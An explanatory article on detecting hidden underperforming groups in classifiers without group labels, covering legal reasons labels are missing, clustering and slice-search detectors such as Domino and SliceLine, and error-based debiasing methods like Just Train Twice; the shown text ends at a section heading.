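# Finding groups on which a classifier performs worse without group labels, and using the findings to reduce bias

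## Performance gaps, missing group labels and the two uses of a detector

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes. For example, it might label a photograph "wolf" or "husky", or a chest X-ray "enlarged heart" or "normal". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. Accuracy is an average, so a classifier can score well and still fail often on some smaller set of cases. If the data record which cases belong to that set, developers can measure accuracy on it separately, but the data often lack this information. A *hidden group* is a set of cases with a shared trait on which the classifier does worse, but which the data don't label. Researchers have built many methods to search for such groups. A *detector* is any method that proposes underperforming groups, or marks individual examples as members of one, without having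 group labels.

### How a good average hides a failing group

*A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases* (Risser, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case in which a neural network distinguished wolves from huskies with reasonable accuracy, but relied on the snow in the background. The table below uses invented figures for a similar classifier.

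| Test photographs | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves on snow | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Huskies on grass | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Wolves on grass | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Huskies on snow | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 927 | 92.7% |

A group here is a combination of animal and background. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which is 40% for huskies on snow. A group's *performance gap* is the difference between the classifier's accuracy on that group and its accuracy on all other cases. The classifier gets 907 of the other 950 photographs right, or 95.5%, so huskies on snow have a gap of about 55 percentage points.

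The cause is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where people will use the classifier. If nine in ten training photographs pair wolves with snow and huskies with grass, a classifier can achieve a low average error using the background alone. *Ordinary training* (empirical risk minimisation) minimises average error and ignores groups, so it can easily produce a classifier that relies on the background. The 900 test photographs that fit the correlation are *aligned* examples, and the 100 that contradict it are *conflicting* examples.

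The failure appears only when someone measures accuracy for each combination of animal and background, which requires background labels. Accuracy is 93.2% on wolves and 92.2% on huskies, and 92.2% on snow and 93.2% on grass, so checking either attribute alone shows a gap of only one point.

For a given overall performance, a group's performance is lowest when every error falls inside the group. If overall performance is *S* and the group makes up a share *x* of the cases, the group's performance can be as low as 1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*, or zero where that number is negative. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, applied this formula to a commercial product that reads chest X-rays. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, averaged 84% across the studies they collected, and women made up 47%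 of the patients. Sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66%. For Asian patients, who typically made up 14% of a dataset, it could be zero even with an overall sensitivity of 85%. (Strictly, *x* should be the group's share of diseased patients, because sensitivity is measured only on them.) These figures are the lowest values consistent with the averages, and they are not evidence that the product fails women or Asian patients.

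### Gaps in errors and gaps in decisions

Whether a classifier appears to perform worse on a group can depend on how errors are counted. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Its accuracy was lower for Black patients than overall (0.83 against 0.87), as was its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears (0.89 against 0.94). But its sensitivity was higher (0.60 against 0.47). It therefore missed a smaller share of the Black patients who had the condition and raised false alarms about a larger share of those who didn't. Whether that counts as worse treatment depends on which mistake does more harm, so any statement of a performance gap has to specify the error rate.

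A gap in decisions can occur without a gap in performance, and vice versa. Suppose a classifier flags people for a fraud check in two groups of 1,000, and 100 people in one group and 300 in the other have broken the rules. If the classifier flags exactly those people, it makes no errors, so there is no performance gap, yet it flags 10% of one group and 30% of the other. Now suppose each group contains 100 rule-breakers and the classifier flags 100 people in each. If it flags all the rule-breakers in one group but only innocent people in the other, the rate of adverse decisions is 10% in both groups, while accuracy is 100% in the first and 80% in the second.

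Some detectors can search for either kind of gap, depending on the score the user supplies. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that accepts any score computed for each person. Measuring accuracy requires both the classifier's output and the true outcome. Measuring demographic parity, which holds when every group receives a given decision at the same rate, requires only the output. The paper's audit of a student-grant algorithm used the rate of "high risk" classifications, so its findings concern how often the algorithm classified people in each group as high risk, not how often it was wrong about them.

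The rate of adverse decisions in each group is directly relevant under European law, which treats a neutral rule that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group as indirect discrimination unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Decisions can also be measured when true outcomes are unknown, and an agency tends to learn the true outcomes only for the people it checks. However, a difference in decision rates between groups does not establish a difference in error rates.

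### Why the labels are missing

In Europe, group labels are missing partly for legal reasons. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally bans the processing of "special categories of personal data". These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent, scientific research under a suitable law, and substantial public interest on the basis of a law. Age and sex are not on the list, so Article 9 does not usually explain why an organisation lacks those labels.

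In 2026 the EU widened the AI Act's exception for bias testing. The original version, in Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, broadly the organisations that develop them or put them on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, replaces that paragraph with a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems keep the exception. It now also covers organisations that use such systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, where bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The amendment bases the exception on the GDPR's substantial public interest clause. The newly covered organisations may use the exception, but the amendment does not require them to test for bias.

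The permission is narrow, covering only processing that is "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. The organisation must secure the data, restrict access, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also be unable to do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, and must record why. On a plain reading, an organisation that could use a detector to find and correct its biases from ordinary data would therefore struggle to justify processing ethnicity. Evidence that detectors miss real groups would make that processing easier to justify.

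Separate amendments to data protection law may follow, but they are not law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a negotiating position on them in October. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report. Even with a legal basis for collecting the data, someone still has to ask people for their ethnicity, and they may decline.

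Little demographic data on medical devices reaches the public, even where EU law is not the obstacle. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 692 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 25, or 3.6%, gave the race or ethnicity of the people concerned, and 19.4% gave age. This is the source of the often-repeated figure of "under 4%", but the share is higher among newer devices. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found race or ethnicity in 26 of 168 summaries from 2024, or 15.5%. Both counts cover only public summaries, and manufacturers may hold data that their summaries leave out.

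Studies that describe the patients in a test set also often leave out how the classifier performed on each group. Among 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products, Walston and colleagues found 45 that gave the racial or ethnic make-up of the patients, and only 8 of those also gave performance for each group. Test sets can also be too small to compare groups. One tuberculosis study had 1,232 patients, a tenth of whom had the disease. Walston and colleagues estimated that a reasonably precise comparison of men and women in that study would need about 1,400 patients of each sex.

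### When the recorded categories are the wrong ones

Even when group labels exist, they may describe something other than the cause of failure. In the chest X-ray data of Bissoto and colleagues, sensitivity was almost the same for men (0.48) and women (0.46), but it varied more with the direction of the X-ray beam. It was 0.59 for images taken from back to front and 0.46 for images taken from front to back, which magnify the outline of the heart. Bissoto and colleagues note that the sex differences found in earlier studies often came from something correlated with sex, such as tubes and other support devices visible in the image. An auditor with only demographic labels would have missed the effect of the beam, or might have attributed an effect of the tubes to sex.

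The dataset has more than 80 annotated factors, which is unusual. Several of the recorded categories showed significant gaps, but a detector still found a group of images on which accuracy was 0.61, well below the result for any tabulated category.

Outside medicine and social policy, there may be no obvious list of categories to record. Risser and colleagues distinguish three cases: the relevant variable is available, it is contained in other recorded information or can be estimated from it, or the developer has only the images and their target labels. Their industrial example is of the third kind. An automatic processing step left a blue veil over some satellite images and biased the classifier. Nobody would think to label images for a blue veil before knowing that it mattered, even though no privacy law prevented it. A team may learn of such a fault only after users complain.

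### A list for investigators or labels for an algorithm

A detector can give people a list of *slices*, the sets of examples it returns as possible hidden groups. Investigators look at each slice, try to work out what its members share, and decide whether the performance gap is real and whether it matters. Holstege and colleagues, for example, call their tool a starting point for assessment by human experts.

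The output can also be used directly for *debiasing*, which means changing a classifier's data, training or decisions to shrink its performance gaps. Many debiasing methods require a group label for each training example, and a detector can supply *inferred group labels* in place of *true group labels*, which come from annotation or records. Bissoto and colleagues try both uses on one model. They suggest that experts investigate the slices that the recorded factors cannot explain, and they pass labels from the discovered groups to a debiasing method as a proof of concept.

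A detector's mistakes can do more harm when an algorithm uses the group labels than when a person investigates them. An investigator can discard a meaningless slice after an afternoon's work, and can recognise a real group even when the slice includes examples from outside it. An algorithm has no such check unless someone builds one in. Neither can help a group that the detector missed.

It helps to count a detector's errors both for whole groups and for individual members. Suppose a test set of 10,000 cases contains four hidden groups, and a detector returns five slices, three of which each match a different true group. The detector's *discovery rate*, the share of true groups it finds, is three out of four, or 75%. Its *false discovery rate*, the share of reported groups that match no true one, is two out of five, or 40%. Suppose also that one of the matching slices has 250 members, its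 true group has 200, and the two share 150. The slice's *precision*, the share of its members that belong to the true group, is 150 out of 250, or 60%. Its *recall*, the share of the true group's members that it includes, is 150 out of 200, or 75%.

The two levels are connected because someone has to choose the rule for when a slice matches a group. Under a rule that required 80% precision, this slice would count as a false discovery and its group as missed. Published discovery rates are therefore hard to interpret without the matching rule.

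Suppose further that the classifier is right on 50% of the true group and on 95% of everyone else, and that the slice is a fair sample of both. Accuracy on the slice is then 68%, so the apparent gap shrinks from 45 points to about 27, which is still ample reason to investigate. As training labels, the same assignments would be wrong for 150 cases, with 100 outsiders counted as members and 50 members counted as outsiders. That is an error rate of 1.5% over all 10,000 cases, but a quarter of the group that needed help would be labeled as outsiders.

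## Detectors that cluster or search the data

To find hidden groups, a detector needs a description of each case, which shows which cases are alike, and a score, which shows how the classifier did on that case. The description can be a row of recorded facts about a person or an *embedding*, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an input. Similar inputs have similar embeddings. The score usually marks whether the classifier was wrong. Detectors differ mainly in how they combine the two, and some use the score much less than one would expect.

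### Splitting a table into clusters

*Hierarchical bias-aware clustering* takes a table of cases and a score for each case. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya published it in 2021 as a way to find users whom a recommender system served badly, and Holstege and colleagues adapted it for their audit of student grants. Their version runs as follows:

1. Put all cases in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one whose scores vary most, as measured by their standard deviation.
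3. Split it in two by similarity of description. For numbers, k-means places two centres, assigns each case to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until nothing changes. For categories, k-modes does the same with the most common values.
4. Keep the split if both parts reach a minimum size and at least one part has an average score as high as the old cluster's.
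5. Repeat from step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

The twelve loan applicants below are invented. Age and income are scaled from 0 to 10, and the score is 1 where the classifier was wrong.

| Applicants | Age and income | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) | A, B, C |
| E, F, G, H | (8, 1), (8, 2), (9, 1), (9, 2) | none |
| I, J, K, L | (4, 9), (6, 9), (5, 8), (5, 10) | I |

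Suppose the first round has separated the high earners, I to L, from the rest. The procedure splits A to H next because its errors have the higher standard deviation. Three of its eight decisions were wrong, which gives 0.48, compared with 0.43 for I to L, where one of four was wrong. K-means puts one centre at (1.5, 1.5) and the other at (8.5, 1.5). This separates the young applicants A to D, with 75% errors, from the older applicants E to H, with none. If the minimum cluster size is three, no cluster of four can split again, so the procedure ends.

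A new applicant at (3, 2) joins the cluster A to D because its centre is the nearest, at 1.6 units, compared with 5.5 for E to H and 7.3 for I to L. Holstege and colleagues added this rule for new cases, which the original method lacked. It lets an auditor check the clusters on data that wasn't used to form them.

K-means does not use the errors to make the split. Suppose the classifier had instead been wrong on B, D, F and H, the low earners whose income is 2 rather than 1. K-means would still divide A to H by age, because their ages differ more than their incomes. Each half would contain 50% errors, so the procedure would miss the group even though the income column alone identifies it perfectly.

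In the procedure as Holstege and colleagues print it, the scores have almost no influence on the clusters. A cluster's average always lies between the averages of its two parts, so one part is always at least as high, and the condition on averages in step 4 never rejects a split. The scores do decide which cluster the procedure tries next, but the audit allowed 1,000 rounds, enough to try every cluster, so the order makes no difference. Only the minimum cluster size limits the splitting. Holstege and colleagues tried minimums of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students and kept the one that gave the best ratio of variation between clusters to variation within them. The tool therefore mostly finds clusters of similar people and then reports which cluster has the worst score.

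A blog post by Selma Muhammad for the City of Amsterdam describes a variant that includes the errors in the clustering, as an extra column with more weight than the others. If an error counts as 10 in the altered example, k-means isolates B, D, F and H. But it would isolate any four errors among those eight applicants, whether or not they had anything else in common. The post describes this trade-off and reports experiments with different weights. It also compares k-means with methods that build clusters from dense regions, which did better on two synthetic datasets with planted pockets of errors. On two real datasets, k-means found the largest gaps. A larger gap does not show that the cluster is a real group, since a heavy enough weight on errors will always produce a large gap.

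### Clustering embeddings

Photographs have no columns to cluster on, and comparing them pixel by pixel is a poor way to tell whether they show similar things. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses the embeddings from the classifier's last layer before the output. Its tool, GEORGE, needs only the examples and their true classes. It trains a classifier in the ordinary way, compresses the embeddings with UMAP, and clusters each class separately, so wolves might divide into those on snow and those on grass.

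Standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these were frequently the rare groups on which the classifier did badly. GEORGE therefore makes more clusters than it needs, looks among them for small ones that its initial clustering missed, and filters out spurious ones. It chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, which compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. GEORGE then uses each example's cluster as its inferred group label for debiasing.

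GEORGE can cluster on how far each example lies across the classifier's decision boundary, but it does not cluster on the errors themselves. Sohoni and colleagues still give a reason to expect its clusters to match failing groups. The classifier's answer depends only on the embedding, so if two groups within a class had identical distributions of embeddings, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ, and a gap of 40 points means that they overlap by at most 60%. However, a clustering algorithm may not divide the examples along that difference. In the altered toy example, k-means still divided the applicants by age even though income separated them perfectly.

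Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Spotlight*, doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It looks for one region of the embedding where the classifier does badly. It uses each example's loss, a penalty that is high when the classifier gives the true class a low probability. The region has a centre μ and a setting τ that controls how narrow it is, and an example with embedding *x* gets the weight

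max(1 − τ‖*x* − μ‖², 0)

which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 further out. Spotlight adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, subject to a minimum total weight. Without that minimum, it could simply settle on the single worst example. To find another region, it reduces the losses of examples it has already covered and searches again.

The minimum also limits how small a group Spotlight can isolate. On 10,000 images, a minimum of 2% means a total weight of at least 200. No image can weigh more than 1, so a hidden group of 50 images can supply at most a quarter of the weight, and the rest must come from images outside the group. d'Eon and colleagues tried minimums from 0.1% to 10% and judged by eye that the smallest regions were too selective and the largest too inclusive. They chose 2% for images and 5% for other data.

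Because Spotlight does not work class by class, it can find failures that cross classes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it found regions of tools that the classifier confused with other tools, and regions of dogs that it confused with other dogs. GEORGE can only subdivide classes, and its clustering failed on ImageNet because each class had only 50 images. On product reviews, one of Spotlight's regions consisted of reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. A list of the worst errors would not have shown this pattern, because the reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled. These interpretations are the Spotlight developers' own, and they describe their findings on two further datasets as more ambiguous.

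Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, put similarity and errors into one formula. Their method is a *mixture model*, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping sources, called components. Each component *j* has a typical region of the embedding, a typical mix of true classes and a typical mix of predicted classes. Domino adjusts the components to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

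Here P(Sⱼ) is the share of examples in component *j*, zᵢ is the embedding of example *i*, yᵢ its true class and ŷᵢ the predicted class. The setting γ determines how much the classes count relative to the embedding.

For example, a photograph of a wolf that the classifier called a husky could belong to either of two components of equal size. Both consist of 95% wolves, but the classifier answered "husky" for 10% of the first component and 90% of the second. If the photograph's embedding is 20 times as likely under the first, then with γ = 1 the odds are 20 to 9 in favour of the first. With γ = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor of 9 from the predictions becomes 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and the photograph goes to the second. The embedding can also produce enormous ratios, because it can contribute 128 numbers and small differences across all of them multiply.

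At γ = 0, the last two factors equal 1, so Domino groups images that look alike, whether or not the classifier fails on them. As γ grows without limit, the best fit makes every component pure, meaning that all its members share one true class and one predicted class. Similarity then matters only for sorting images within each combination of true and predicted class. Two classes give four combinations, so Domino's 25 components allow about six for each. Ten classes give 100 combinations, which is too many for 25 components to all be pure.

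A high γ can also exaggerate a performance gap. In the earlier wolf and husky example, the classifier was right on 25 of 50 wolves on grass. Domino may put the 25 failures in one component and the 25 successes in another, and the slice it reports will then show 0% accuracy instead of 50%. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, warn that all such methods can exaggerate gaps because they optimise for returning errors. An investigator should therefore work out what the examples in the slice have in common and measure accuracy on new examples that fit that description.

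Domino returns those of the 25 components in which the mix of predicted classes differs most from the mix of true classes. If a component contained equal numbers of wolves classified as huskies and huskies classified as wolves, the two mixes would be the same even though every prediction was wrong. A high γ helps by putting the two kinds of error in separate components. Domino also describes each slice in words using CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs that gives matching images and phrases similar embeddings. It takes the slice's average embedding, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase from a long list that best matches the result.

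Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried a simpler design that added each example's loss to its embedding as one more number. It often failed, probably because the other numbers outweighed the loss. PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, makes a similar idea work by compressing the classifier's own embedding to two numbers. It takes one class at a time, adds the classifier's confidence in the true class, multiplied by a weight *w*, as a third number, and fits a mixture model to all three. It chooses the number of clusters using a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra clusters. It then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, so a large cluster with many errors can rank above a tiny one in which every example is misclassified.

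### How the embedding limits the search

None of these methods can isolate a group that the features they use do not distinguish. The student-grant data, for example, had three columns with 160 possible combinations of values, and two students with the same combination always land in the same cluster. If the classifier treated them differently for some other reason, no clustering of those columns could reveal it. This limit is harder to see with embeddings than in a table, because nobody can list what the numbers represent.

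The classifier's own embedding is useful because a gap in accuracy must leave some trace in it, but training may discard information that doesn't help predict the class. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings while keeping the rest of Domino fixed. On everyday photographs, CLIP's embeddings beat the audited classifier's own by nearly 15 points on average in precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the true group. The advantage was much smaller for spurious correlations. A classifier that relies on a background must represent it, so its own embedding already contains the information the detector needs.

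An outside embedding has its own weaknesses. CLIP, for example, is likely to represent chest X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a substitute on about 90,000 X-rays with their radiology reports. They also warn that embeddings trained on web images may carry social biases, and they ask whether some underrepresented groups are less likely to appear as slices. In tests by Plumb and colleagues, detectors that used the audited classifier's embedding were less sensitive to which visual features defined a group. All the detectors did worse when the definition included an object's position in the image.

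Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, ran Domino's mixture model on chest X-rays with embeddings of the image, the report, the technical metadata and their combinations. No choice was best throughout:

- When the classifier had seen too few side views of one condition, metadata alone gave a precision-at-10 of 0.91, against 0.62 for images alone. The metadata recorded the view, so the detector had the answer among its inputs.
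- When the researchers corrupted the labels of front views, metadata alone fell to 0.36, against 0.67 for images, even though the metadata recorded that trait too. More than half of the metadata runs produced no valid slice.

An auditor who does not know the type of failure in advance cannot tell which embedding to prefer. Where no good embedding exists, a team can build a description of the data by hand. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's runs by measurements from its logs, such as how often the agent moved between exploring, editing and testing.

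### Searching combinations of recorded features

Someone has to work out what the members of a cluster share. If the data have named columns, a detector can instead search through readable rules, such as "under 25 and works evenings". This search is difficult because there are so many possible rules. Ten columns of five values each give 6¹⁰ − 1, or about 60 million, because a rule can fix one value in each column or leave the column open.

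*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, which searches for slices defined by one condition, then two, and so on. It keeps a slice if the difference in errors between the slice and the other cases is large enough and passes a significance test. Once a slice qualifies, Slice Finder does not report narrower slices inside it, and it stops when it has found the requested number. The resulting rules are short and general, but they can hide larger gaps within a slice. For example, if "under 25" qualifies with a modest gap, Slice Finder will not report that the gap is three times as large for people under 25 who work evenings.

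Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object to this, and replace the conditions with a single score:

score = α(slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α)(*n* / slice size − 1)

where *n* is the number of cases. The first part rewards a high error rate, the second penalises a small slice, and α sets the balance. SliceLine returns the slices with the highest scores, provided that the score is above zero and the slice reaches a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 cases, whichever is larger.

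Suppose a classifier makes 800 errors on 10,000 cases, and a slice of 500 cases contains 160 of those errors. The slice's error rate is 32%, four times the overall 8%. With α = 0.95, SliceLine's score for the slice is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 19 = 1.9. With α = 0.5, the score is −8, so SliceLine would not report the slice.

At α = 0.5, the default in the published algorithm, SliceLine would never report anything. The ratio of error rates equals the slice's share of all errors times *n* divided by the slice size. That share cannot exceed 1, so with equal weights the penalty is always at least as large as the reward. The documentation of Sliceline, a separate Python library, gives a default of 0.6. Under the published formula, a slice with 5% of the cases would then have to contain more than 68% of all errors to score above zero. At α = 0.95, it would need just over 10%. A user who keeps a low default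 could easily conclude that a classifier has no failing groups.

SliceLine can search exhaustively because a slice never has more cases or errors than any broader slice that contains it. Suppose, in the same data, that one slice has 600 cases and 90 errors, and another has 250 cases and 60 errors. Their intersection has at most 250 cases and 60 errors, and it needs at least 100 cases to qualify. Its highest possible score is therefore 1.2 at α = 0.95, which it would reach with 100 cases and 60 errors. If SliceLine is looking for the single worst slice and has already found one that scores 1.9, it can skip the intersection and every narrower slice inside it without checking them against the data. The result is the same list that a full search would give.

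*Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates* (Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm) reuses the results of earlier runs when the data or the classifier changes. Reruns are up to ten times faster and, by default, still give the same list of groups.

SliceLine has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because users typically set a large minimum slice size and inspect the results by hand. No one inspects the slices when an algorithm uses them directly.

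### Naming groups through concepts and language models

Images can also yield readable rules if something first turns them into words. CB-SLICE, from Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, does this for *concept bottleneck models*. These are classifiers that first estimate a list of human-readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a skin lesion, and then predict the class from those estimates alone. CB-SLICE takes the examples that the classifier got wrong and proceeds in three steps:

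1. It sets each concept to "absent" and to "present" in turn, measures how much the predicted class changes, and averages the two changes, weighted by the classifier's own estimate of the concept. For each true class, it keeps the concepts with the largest effect.
2. It clusters the errors with a mixture model on the estimates of those concepts. Two extra terms favour clusters whose members share both their true and their estimated concepts.
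3. It changes the concepts again, and names each cluster after those that most affect which cluster an example belongs to.

The explanation thus comes from the classifier's own calculation, whereas Domino's phrases come from a separate network. But the weighting in step 1 can make the score underrate confident mistakes. If the classifier is 99% sure of a concept that is absent, the change that would correct the mistake gets a weight of only 1%. CB-SLICE also clusters only errors, so a user has to return to the full data to measure any performance gap. It requires a particular type of classifier and concept labels, which are a form of metadata, and it cannot name a cluster "blue veil" unless that concept is on the list.

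HiBug2 works with other image models. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, it asks a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to tag each object in an image, and then searches for combinations of tags associated with errors. In effect it searches a table, as SliceLine does, but a model fills in the columns. Zhang and colleagues place LADDER in the same family, and object that separate tags cannot easily express relations, such as one object hiding another, and that the number of combinations grows too fast.

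Their own tool, GH-ESD, tests whether whole sentences describe weaknesses of models that locate objects in images. It outputs a list of sentences with the objects that match them. A language model proposes likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night", from a description of the task, and further ones from captions of a sample of the images. A vision-language model then judges whether each object fits each sentence, and GH-ESD compares its scores for answering "yes" and "no" to obtain a number between 0 and 1. If a sentence describes a real weakness, the tested model's errors should become more common as this number rises.

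To test this, GH-ESD sorts the objects that score above 0.5 and fits a straight line to errors against scores in successive stretches of the list. It keeps the sentence if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. This test looks too easy to pass by chance. A stretch can contain as few as five objects, and if these score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and the last two are errors, the slope is 30. Zhang and colleagues also offer a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation. Either version can find only weaknesses that a language model has proposed.

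### Choosing settings without the answer

Each of these tools has settings that affect what it finds, but a user who needs a detector doesn't have the true groups to tune them against. Some tools choose settings automatically, as GEORGE does with the silhouette score, but such criteria measure how compact and well separated the clusters are, not whether the classifier fails on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does not underperform on them. The user must judge coherence by eye, and may stop adjusting once the slices match expectations.

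Plumb and colleagues could measure how a detector's settings affect its results because they used synthetic images with planted failures. On 20 such setups, they varied one setting of each tool and recorded the discovery rate. Spotlight's rate was 88% with a minimum weight of 1% or 2%, but 49% with 0.5% and 48% with 4%. Domino's was 48% with γ = 5, 72% with 10 and 60% with 20. PlaneSpot's rose from 57% with no weight on confidence to 95% with *w* = 0.025. Spotlight's two best settings did equally well overall but found different groups, depending on how narrowly the group was defined. Running a detector at several settings is therefore safer than looking for a single best one, although it gives the user more slices to check.

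| Detector | Description it uses | True outcomes | Output | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware clustering | Recorded columns | Only if the score requires them | Clusters covering all cases | Score, minimum size, number of rounds |
| GEORGE | Classifier's own embedding | Needed | Clusters within each class | Set automatically |
| Spotlight | Classifier's own embedding | Needed | Regions of high loss | Minimum weight, number of regions |
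| Domino | Outside embedding, such as CLIP | Needed | Slices with a short description | γ, number of components |
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's own embedding, in two dimensions | Needed | Ranked clusters within a class | Weight on confidence |
| Slice Finder | Recorded columns | Needed | Rules, broadest first | Minimum difference, significance level |
| SliceLine | Recorded columns | Needed | Rules, highest score first | α, minimum size, number of conditions |
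| CB-SLICE | Estimated concepts | Needed, with concept labels | Clusters of errors with key concepts | Numbers of concepts and clusters, weight of the extra terms |
| HiBug2, LADDER | Machine-made attributes | Needed | Combinations of attributes | Attributes to generate, error threshold |
| GH-ESD | Fit to proposed sentences | Needed | Sentences with matching objects | Thresholds for fit and slope |

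## Detectors that treat a model's errors as group labels

A detector can also use a model's errors directly as group labels, without searching for similar cases. For example, a model that tells wolves from huskies by background alone misclassifies exactly the photographs whose background is unusual for the animal, such as wolves on grass, so its errors can replace the missing background labels. Most of the methods below deliberately train a limited or biased model and use its errors to train a better one.

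### Why early errors fall on conflicting examples

These detectors depend on the order in which networks learn features. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) found that a spurious correlation hurt accuracy only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the right one. It used coloured images of handwritten digits, 99% of which had the colour assigned to their digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50% on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% for a network trained without the correlation. The same correlation did almost no harm to a network trained to name the colour, which scored 99.97%.

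In the harmful case, the loss on aligned examples quickly fell towards zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose before falling. Early in training, most of the model's errors are therefore on conflicting examples. In the harmless case, the two losses were almost indistinguishable, so errors would be little help in identifying conflicting examples.

### Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure

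The simplest method comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop after a set number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies. These form the *error set*.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example from the error set several times and every other example once.
4. Train a new model on it.

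Steps 1 and 2 make up the detector, and steps 3 and 4 reduce the bias. The invented figures below show how to judge the detector when true group labels are available.

| Training photographs | Number | In the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves on snow | 450 | 18 |
| Huskies on grass | 450 | 22 |
| Wolves on grass | 50 | 38 |
| Huskies on snow | 50 | 42 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 |

Of the 120 examples in the error set, 80 are conflicting, so the set's precision is 67%. There are 100 conflicting examples in all, so its recall is 80%.

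Real error sets have been much less precise. Liu and colleagues measured them on four standard datasets, counting only the group on which an ordinary model did worst. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Recall | Precision | Share of training data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | about 5% |
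| CelebA (blond hair) | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | about 9% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | about 11% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | about 30% |

Precision is low here partly because conflicting examples from other groups count as false alarms. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of landbirds over land and 95% of waterbirds over water. Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group was in the error set. Their figures imply that the set contained about 38% of the landbirds on water, and that recall was about 50% and precision about 45% for both conflicting groups together. More than half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model misclassified them because waterbirds make up only 23% of the images.

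Learning from Failure, the older method, trains two models side by side and gives each example a weight instead of a yes-or-no label. The biased model minimises the loss (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the labelled class. Compared with the usual loss, −log *p*, this multiplies an example's influence on training by *p*^*q*. With *q* = 0.5, an example with *p* = 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence, and one with *p* = 0.01 keeps 10%. Training therefore concentrates on examples the model already gets right, which strengthens its bias.

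The second model uses the usual loss, but each example counts in proportion to

weight = biased model's loss / (biased model's loss + second model's loss)

with both losses measured as −log *p*. If a wolf on grass has a loss of 3 under the biased model and 1 under the second, its weight is 0.75. A wolf on snow with losses of 0.1 and 0.4 gets 0.2.

### Searching for the split that does most damage

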